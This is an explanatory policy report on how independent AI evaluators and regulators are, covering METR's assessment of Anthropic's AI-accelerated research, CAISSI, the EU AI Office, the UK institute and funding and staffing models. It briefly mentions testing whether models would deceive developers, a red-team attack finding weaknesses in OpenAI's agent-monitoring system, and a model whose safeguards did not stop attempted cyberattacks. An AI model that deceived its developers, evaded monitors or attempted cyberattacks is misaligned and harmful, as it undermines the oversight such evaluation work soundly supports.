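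The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, probably too few to measure the effects well. The changes may also have depended on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would have left room for bribes, and re-checks without random assignment would have left auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment with a fee below the cost of the work would still have encouraged auditors to skip readings. Some non-experimental evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped separately.

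An AI law that copied only one part, such as the central fund, might therefore not produce the same result. Re-checking an AI evaluation would also be harder than re-checking a chimney measurement. Two laboratories can use the same standard method on a chimney, but evaluators still disagree about how to test whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the largest agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

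Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed the top rating, AAA, to sell them to cautious investors. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several rating agencies and hire the most generous. A strict agency lost the fee and risked losing later deals, since a few banks supplied much of the business. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

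That figure shows that the ratings were badly wrong, but not that the fees were the cause, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging issuers before Standard & Poor's did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap closed once both did.

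Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies, both of credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings of an agency paid by issuers with those of one paid by investors, and found that they differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

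Issuers still generally choose and pay their rating agencies, despite attempts at reform. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main agencies to charge for their initial reviews, so that a strict agency would earn something even if the issuer chose another. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to new complex securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law, the Dodd–Frank Act, ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the assignment system.

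### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, does not charge the AI companies it evaluates. METR says its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised around $71 million in commitments (METR's *Updates*).

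AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its tests. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, discussing METR's conflicting incentives, explained that it used to be open to some of these donations, but not from senior decision-makers (elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*).

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help to build their successors, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They also saw forecasts for a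 future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic widened METR's access during the project. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

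METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index that combines many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

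Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

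METR had more freedom over its conclusions. Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR used this freedom to criticise Anthropic's account. In a public August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the figure was above 2, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but METR also thought Anthropic might already have crossed the early warning threshold in its safety policy.

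Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, so METR's review may not have been the cause. But nobody outside the company could have seen how far its private estimate differed from its public one unless an evaluator had read both.

### How independent METR is

The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges points out that METR has a small staff and has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority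 METR has over it.

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank supervisor has legal powers and doesn't need the bank's invitation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026, it publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR deeper access a few months later. The November finding of rapid acceleration was a milder test because it supported Amodei, who had already warned in public that AI was speeding up AI research and urged the industry to slow down. METR has not yet published anything that forced Anthropic to cancel a profitable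 launch.

The terms also vary between projects. Before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September, METR (2026) assessed it mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 tests and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers could not tell from METR's name alone that Anthropic had much more say over the wording of one of the two documents than of the other.

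Anthropic selects all of its evaluators. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy, and it has begun talks with Hugging Face. Its independence criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company they assess. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to help companies use Claude, so it could have more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

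### OpenAI and the American testing centre

The contracts that OpenAI was finalising with outside assessors in October 2026 could secure access better than an informal invitation, because OpenAI could not withdraw access without breaking them. But if OpenAI also pays the assessors a fee that it can decline to renew, they will have the same problem as the rating agencies.

Evaluators' access also depends on a company's employees, and OpenAI had just dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact, though the work has continued. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

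Taxpayers fund CAISI, the American testing centre, so no developer can cut its budget after an unwelcome result. But its agreements are voluntary, so a developer that distrusts the centre can refuse to take part. Because the centre no longer publishes its research, the public may not learn what it found about the developers that do take part.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
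|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The law requires visits | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The law requires visits | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR for conclusions, Anthropic for confidential evidence |
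| CAISSI | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The government, within its agreements |

### Illinois's audit law and the dispute over licences

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These developers will then no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by withdrawing an evaluator's invitation.

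However, a legal duty to be audited does not guarantee an honest audit. Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, but auditors still falsified their readings. If each AI company can choose and pay its auditor, then replace it the next year, a lenient auditor could win business in the same way, even if it owns no shares in the company.

Illinois could guard against this by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and having a second firm repeat a random sample of the work. A charge on all the developers could pay for both, and some proposals would use such a charge to fund a whole regulator. Random assignment would work less well than it did in Gujarat, because there are only a few large developers and few firms have the skills to assess them.

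This shortage also affects the argument over licensing. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

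Without licensing, a developer could hire an inexperienced or friendly firm and call the result independent. A regulator that licensed evaluators could require technical skill, ban conflicts of interest and remove evaluators who wrote misleading reports. But Gujarat's auditors were certified, and the threat of losing their certificates did little while nobody re-checked their readings. A licensing system would therefore need money to inspect evaluators' work.

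Licences can also shut out competitors. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised certain rating agencies, and many investment rules then relied on their ratings. It recognised few newcomers, and mergers had reduced the number of recognised agencies to three by the end of 2000. A strict AI licence might similarly favour large consultancies over small research groups, and a hostile government could refuse one to an evaluator that embarrassed it. A public register that disclosed evaluators' clients and funding would carry less of this risk but would not keep out bad evaluators.

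### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help rivals catch up, and would speed up the progress that worries METR. But a company could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, and readers who see only a redaction can't tell why it was made.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She points out that outsiders can hardly judge an evaluator who publishes only a verdict, and that openness would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Publication would then serve some of the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat. It could also help other companies learn which safety methods work.

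Outside evaluators can be a security risk, because a group that works inside several rival companies would be a valuable target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

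METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)). Evaluators can also keep files from leaving the building by working on the developer's own equipment. Neither measure helps readers judge evidence that the company has removed.

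A second evaluator could read the full report and publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports its conclusions. This would be the closest option to a Gujarat re-check, but it would let more people see the company's secrets. Alternatively, a neutral referee could decide which redactions were necessary, or the company could agree to release the evidence after a fixed period, when rivals would gain less from it. Late release would do little to help anyone deciding whether the current model was safe.

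Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, as Kelsey Piper suggested. Mowshowitz, who praised the company for allowing the study but wanted fewer cuts, supports the idea. A subpoena would let legislators read the material without Anthropic's consent, though they would need technical staff to interpret it and would have to keep it from leaking.

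## How independent AI regulators are from governments and industry

A regulator with legal powers could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But politicians create regulators, choose their leaders and usually fund them, so even a regulator that can resist pressure from companies may be unable to resist it from ministers.

### What protects a regulator

A regulator's legal basis determines who can abolish it. Only a legislature can repeal the statute that created a regulator, but a minister can usually rename or close an office that the ministry set up itself. A president who needs the Senate's approval for appointments has less freedom to install a loyal supporter than a minister who chooses alone. A fixed term protects the person appointed, provided nobody can dismiss her early without a good reason, such as misconduct.

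An AI regulator's reporting line, budget and right to publish affect its daily work. If it reports to a minister, the minister hears about unwelcome findings first and can press it to reconsider them. If legislators vote on its budget every year, they can punish it for those findings, which is harder when the money comes from a levy or the regulator's own income. If it can publish without permission, the public can see when a minister ignores its findings.

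One gap in a regulator's independence can undo its other protections. The US Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't withhold its funding. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment.

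### Protection from politicians and from industry

Arrangements that protect a regulator from politicians can make it more dependent on industry. In February 2025, the Trump administration targeted the American testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, in mass dismissals of recently hired staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the institute survived partly because technology companies supported it. It therefore depended partly on the industry whose products it tested for protection from the government. Musk led the president's cost-cutting effort, which threatened the institute's staff, and his company xAI had also signed a testing agreement with the institute.

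Independence from politicians also makes regulators less accountable to voters. It is a political choice how much danger to accept in return for better medicines or faster growth, but voters cannot remove an official with a long, protected term. An AI regulator who overestimated a danger could keep useful products off the market for years.

One compromise is to protect a body's findings but leave the decisions to elected politicians and the officials who answer to them. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes its conclusions, but cannot change aviation rules. The Secretary of Transportation can reject its recommendations, but must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons that voters can judge.

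### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American testing centre has no statute of its own. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, after an executive order by President Biden, and put it inside NIST, the standards agency. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described its work as developing safety guidelines and cooperating with civil society, business and allied countries.

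Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on security risks and foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. In 2026 it became CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

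In May 2026 the centre also announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

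In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced AI models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Senator Ted Budd's office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The National Institute of Standards and Technology was also to help set up the process by 1 August, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

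A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

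A good argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let the centre publish where possible. He pointed out in his letter that the centre's earlier reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

The centre still published some of its work. In July it and the UK AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment and complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. A critical report on an American company's model would be stronger evidence of independence, because the administration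 has more reason to protect American companies.

### The White House reporting line

Two former officials said in an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News on 8 November, that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared officials might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

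The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and neither confirmed nor denied the reporting line. It said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure that America kept its lead.

The account rests on two anonymous sources, and there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal reporting line is hard to check because it may leave no written record. In August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. Wang's report concerned the Census Bureau, but NIST is also part of the department, so its staff may have lost a rule they could have cited if someone asked them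 to change a result.

The centre could also be free to reach its own conclusions and still have little influence. No official or company has a legal duty to act on its findings. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier. But Transformer found that the centre's results seemed to have mattered little compared with a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

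### The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers, but it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. The Commission created it in 2024 within its digital department, and the AI Act gives the powers to the Commission itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the fines in the EU's courts.

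The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the EU's AI Office is well protected from any single country's ministers. It is less protected from the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes investment in European AI. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed a fine on Google's advertising business during a trade dispute with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. A decision on an American AI model could meet the same pressure, although the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Office to dangerous models.

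The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. It has no statutory basis and can neither force a developer to hand over a model nor block a release. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had promised a law to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but the institute is still part of the department.

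Formally, then, the British institute is about as exposed to politicians as the American centre, but Transformer judges it more influential. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models and the American centre with none. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its budget, even after a loan raised the centre's budget to about $15 million this year.

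Money and access to the prime minister may therefore explain more of the difference than formal independence does. But a new government could withdraw both, and an institute that depends on ministers' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

All three bodies belong to organisations that also promote the AI industry. The United States once had the same arrangement for nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build reactors and also make sure the reactors were safe. In 1965, an update of its study of the worst possible reactor accident estimated that such an accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not release the work until 1973.

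In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and promotion work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Most of the old safety staff moved to the new regulator. A presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional attitude still influenced how the regulator worked. Separating the two jobs had removed an official conflict of interest but had not immediately changed how staff thought.

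Critics later complained that the nuclear regulator was too cautious. An agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity has a reason to be overly careful. The regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2011, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An AI regulator with no interest in the industry's growth might need a similar change to its mission.

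### Bills to put the American centre into law

Transformer reports that some American legislators have considered moving the testing centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and into the Department of Energy, State or Defense. The AI Security and Innovation Act would begin with a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. It would also establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

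The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current appropriation. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

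A statute would prevent Commerce Secretaries from abolishing the centre on their own. But under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the Secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary, so the appointment and reporting line would stay under political control. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June, would also let the Secretary choose the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

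The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would give similar responsibilities to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary could act alone in appointing this official, while every other under secretary in the department needs the Senate's approval. The bill does not mention the testing centre. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

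Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### The Federal Reserve and the power to dismiss

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has much stronger protection. The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them, for terms of 14 years. One term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in a four-year term, though governors often leave early. The law lets the president dismiss them only "for cause". The bank pays its expenses from its own income, mainly interest on bonds, so Congress does not vote on its budget.

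None of the AI bodies has a comparable combination.

| | American centre | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Commerce Department | Commission | Government | Act of Congress |
| Leaders chosen by | The administration | Commission | Its department | President and Senate |
| Fixed, protected term | No | No | No | 14 years |
| Money | Yearly vote in Congress | EU budget | Department's budget | Its own income |
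| Can compel companies | No | Yes, through the Commission | No | Yes |
| Publication controlled by | The administration | Commission | Its department | The Board |

The Federal Reserve's independence from politicians has sometimes come with close ties to banks. Commercial banks elect two thirds of the directors of its 12 regional Reserve Banks, and all the directors used to help choose the Reserve Banks' presidents. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took that vote away from the directors who represent commercial banks.

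Congress may no longer be able to limit the president's power to dismiss an AI regulator's leaders. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on a 1935 Supreme Court ruling that upheld such limits. In September 2025 the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, Trump v. Slaughter, and at the December hearing most of the justices seemed ready to side with the president.

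If the president's argument is right, a president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator in her first week, even if the law gave her a protected five-year term. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is different because of its unusual structure and history. When Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025, the Court left her in office while it considered her case. A new AI agency could not easily claim the same history. Congress could still protect it in other ways, for example by requiring it to publish its findings by a fixed date.

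### Drug companies' fees at the FDA

Industry fees can free a regulator from yearly budget fights. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and the FDA has agreed to deadlines in return. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. A drug company pays even if the FDA rejects its drug, and it cannot choose a more lenient reviewer, as bond issuers could with credit rating agencies before 2008.

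The FDA's drug reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access to new drugs. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years.

But the deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, the capture scholar, found with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from hurried decisions rather than from reviewers' wish to please the companies that pay the fees. Industry also gains influence when the fee law comes up for renewal every five years, because the FDA negotiates the terms with the companies and would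 lose much of its staff if the fees stopped.

An AI regulator with a short review period could face similar pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a plan that would require the American centre to test models before release but would not let it block their release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to test every model on time.

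### A regulator funded by the AI industry

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop.

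Hassabis has proposed that developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell models in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

The heads of the other two leading labs proposed different models. Anthropic's chief executive suggested something like the Federal Aviation Administration, and OpenAI's suggested an international system like the one for nuclear technology. Kat Duffy suggests in *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that the FINRA model appeals to the Trump administration because it relies more on industry than on a new bureaucracy or international cooperation. Supporters also hope that an industry body could act faster than Congress.

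FINRA's funding model may not work well for AI regulation. Because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of them could hurt it by withholding money. If five AI developers split a $100 million budget equally, a regulator that angered one of them could lose $20 million, a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy set by the government would reduce this threat. FINRA also requires public representatives to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public representatives can develop conflicts of interest over time.

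Regulating AI also raises problems that regulating stockbroking does not. A body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. Allied governments might not trust standards from an American organisation funded by American companies. Developers also currently decide, for each release, what evaluators may see.

The tests are also immature. Elham Tabassi, who worked on the American centre in its early days, says the new body would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". Once a test decides whether a company may sell a model, developers have a reason to train the model to pass it. They could also run the test privately and submit the model only when they knew it would pass. The public might then take a pass to mean the model was safe.

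Nguyen and colleagues propose separate funding for different jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Research institutes and civil liberties groups would carry out the evaluations. Companies would promise money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally. The body would agree in advance which findings to publish, share only with the developer or classify. It would also certify a company's continuing safety procedures rather than one version of a model, and reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

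Those safeguards would address much of the concern about who pays, but the companies would still have to accept them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the first independent checks itself because no private market for them exists yet. Private firms could take over later with government approval.

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that government bodies are politically fragile, citing the fate of the AI Safety Institute, and that industry-funded ones drift towards whatever their members can agree on. He proposes a research institute with a permanent endowment that donors could not take back. Covering its $12 million annual budget with a 4% payout would require an endowment of about $300 million. The institute would study companies'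 incentives and safety rules without access to their private models, so it could not replace a testing centre.

No FINRA-style body for AI is known to exist as of early December. In September, Trump instead asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

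## How regulators get and keep expert staff

A regulator with strong legal powers and a secure budget will still depend on the companies it oversees if it can't hire people who understand their models. Most of those people work for the companies, which pay far more.

### Headcounts, budgets and pay

| | Staff | Budget | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centre (CAISSI) | No official figure | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | $143,913 or $169,279 for proposed new posts |
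| EU AI Office | More than 125 | €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 | From a little over €4,000 a month for contract staff, before allowances |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 advertisements |
| New York's AI office | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Many of the EU AI Office's staff work on funding research and promoting AI rather than on supervising developers. A 2025 state law placed New York's office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the office is still new. California gave its duties under SB 53 to existing bodies, such as the Attorney General's office.

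The American centre's budget figures come from IFP, a think tank. The salaries come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, in which NIST requests 34 more posts at the centre. Even the higher salary is less than a third of the median pay of Anthropic's engineers, which is about $557,000 including equity. Before the reported pause in the centre's publications, NIST told Congress that the extra money would let it publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four.

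IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do all the work given to it in the administration's AI plan. The estimate assumes that a typical technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and that senior researchers earn more.

Regulators face obstacles to recruitment besides pay. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of them hiring. The centre also expects staff to work in person and employs only US citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers that American AI companies rely on.

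### Turnover at the American centre

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then dropped him within days.

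Accounts differ on why Burns was replaced. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court over the military's use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites sources who said only that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork.

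Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned as CAISI director in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

The centre may also lose three other senior officials. In October the administration was planning to move them to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The British institute has more than three times the centre's staff, so the centre probably employs only a few dozen people, and losing three experienced ones would matter.

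Job security used to be one of the government's advantages as an employer. President Biden's "AI Talent Surge" had brought 250 specialists into government by October 2024. Four months later, Lawfare reported that planned dismissals threatened the programme. In October 2025 the Commerce Department laid off between 440 and 600 people, some of them at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the layoffs (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)). An engineer who could earn three times as much elsewhere has little reason to take a government job that is also insecure.

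### Ways to fill the gap

The British institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries, which makes up about half of total pay at the top level. In the United States, IFP points to special pay authorities that let NIST pay senior scientists more than the usual cap. The ministers or managers who approve special pay could decline to renew it after an unwelcome finding.

**Fixed-term hires.** Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The EU AI Office also hires many specialists on temporary contracts. People are more willing to take a large pay cut for two years than for a career, but they start thinking about their next job almost as soon as they arrive, and they take what they have learned with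 them when they leave.

In a secondment, a university or nonprofit can lend a researcher to an American agency while remaining her employer. That gives her a job to return to, but also a reason not to embarrass her employer or its funders. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* notes that Britain, Singapore and Canada also bring in people from private companies, where the conflict of interest is more direct.

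**Funded fellowships.** A bill in Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships. NIST would get staff it could not otherwise afford, but donors could influence which subjects it had the staff to study.

Only about a third of the $16 million increase that NIST requested for the centre would pay for salaries and benefits. Much of the rest would pay for research contracts, outside services and equipment. Contractors can start quickly, but some also work for AI developers, and an agency that contracts out all its testing will eventually have no staff who can tell whether the tests were good. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a permanent, government-sponsored laboratory, which would have more flexibility than a department and more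 continuity than a series of contracts.

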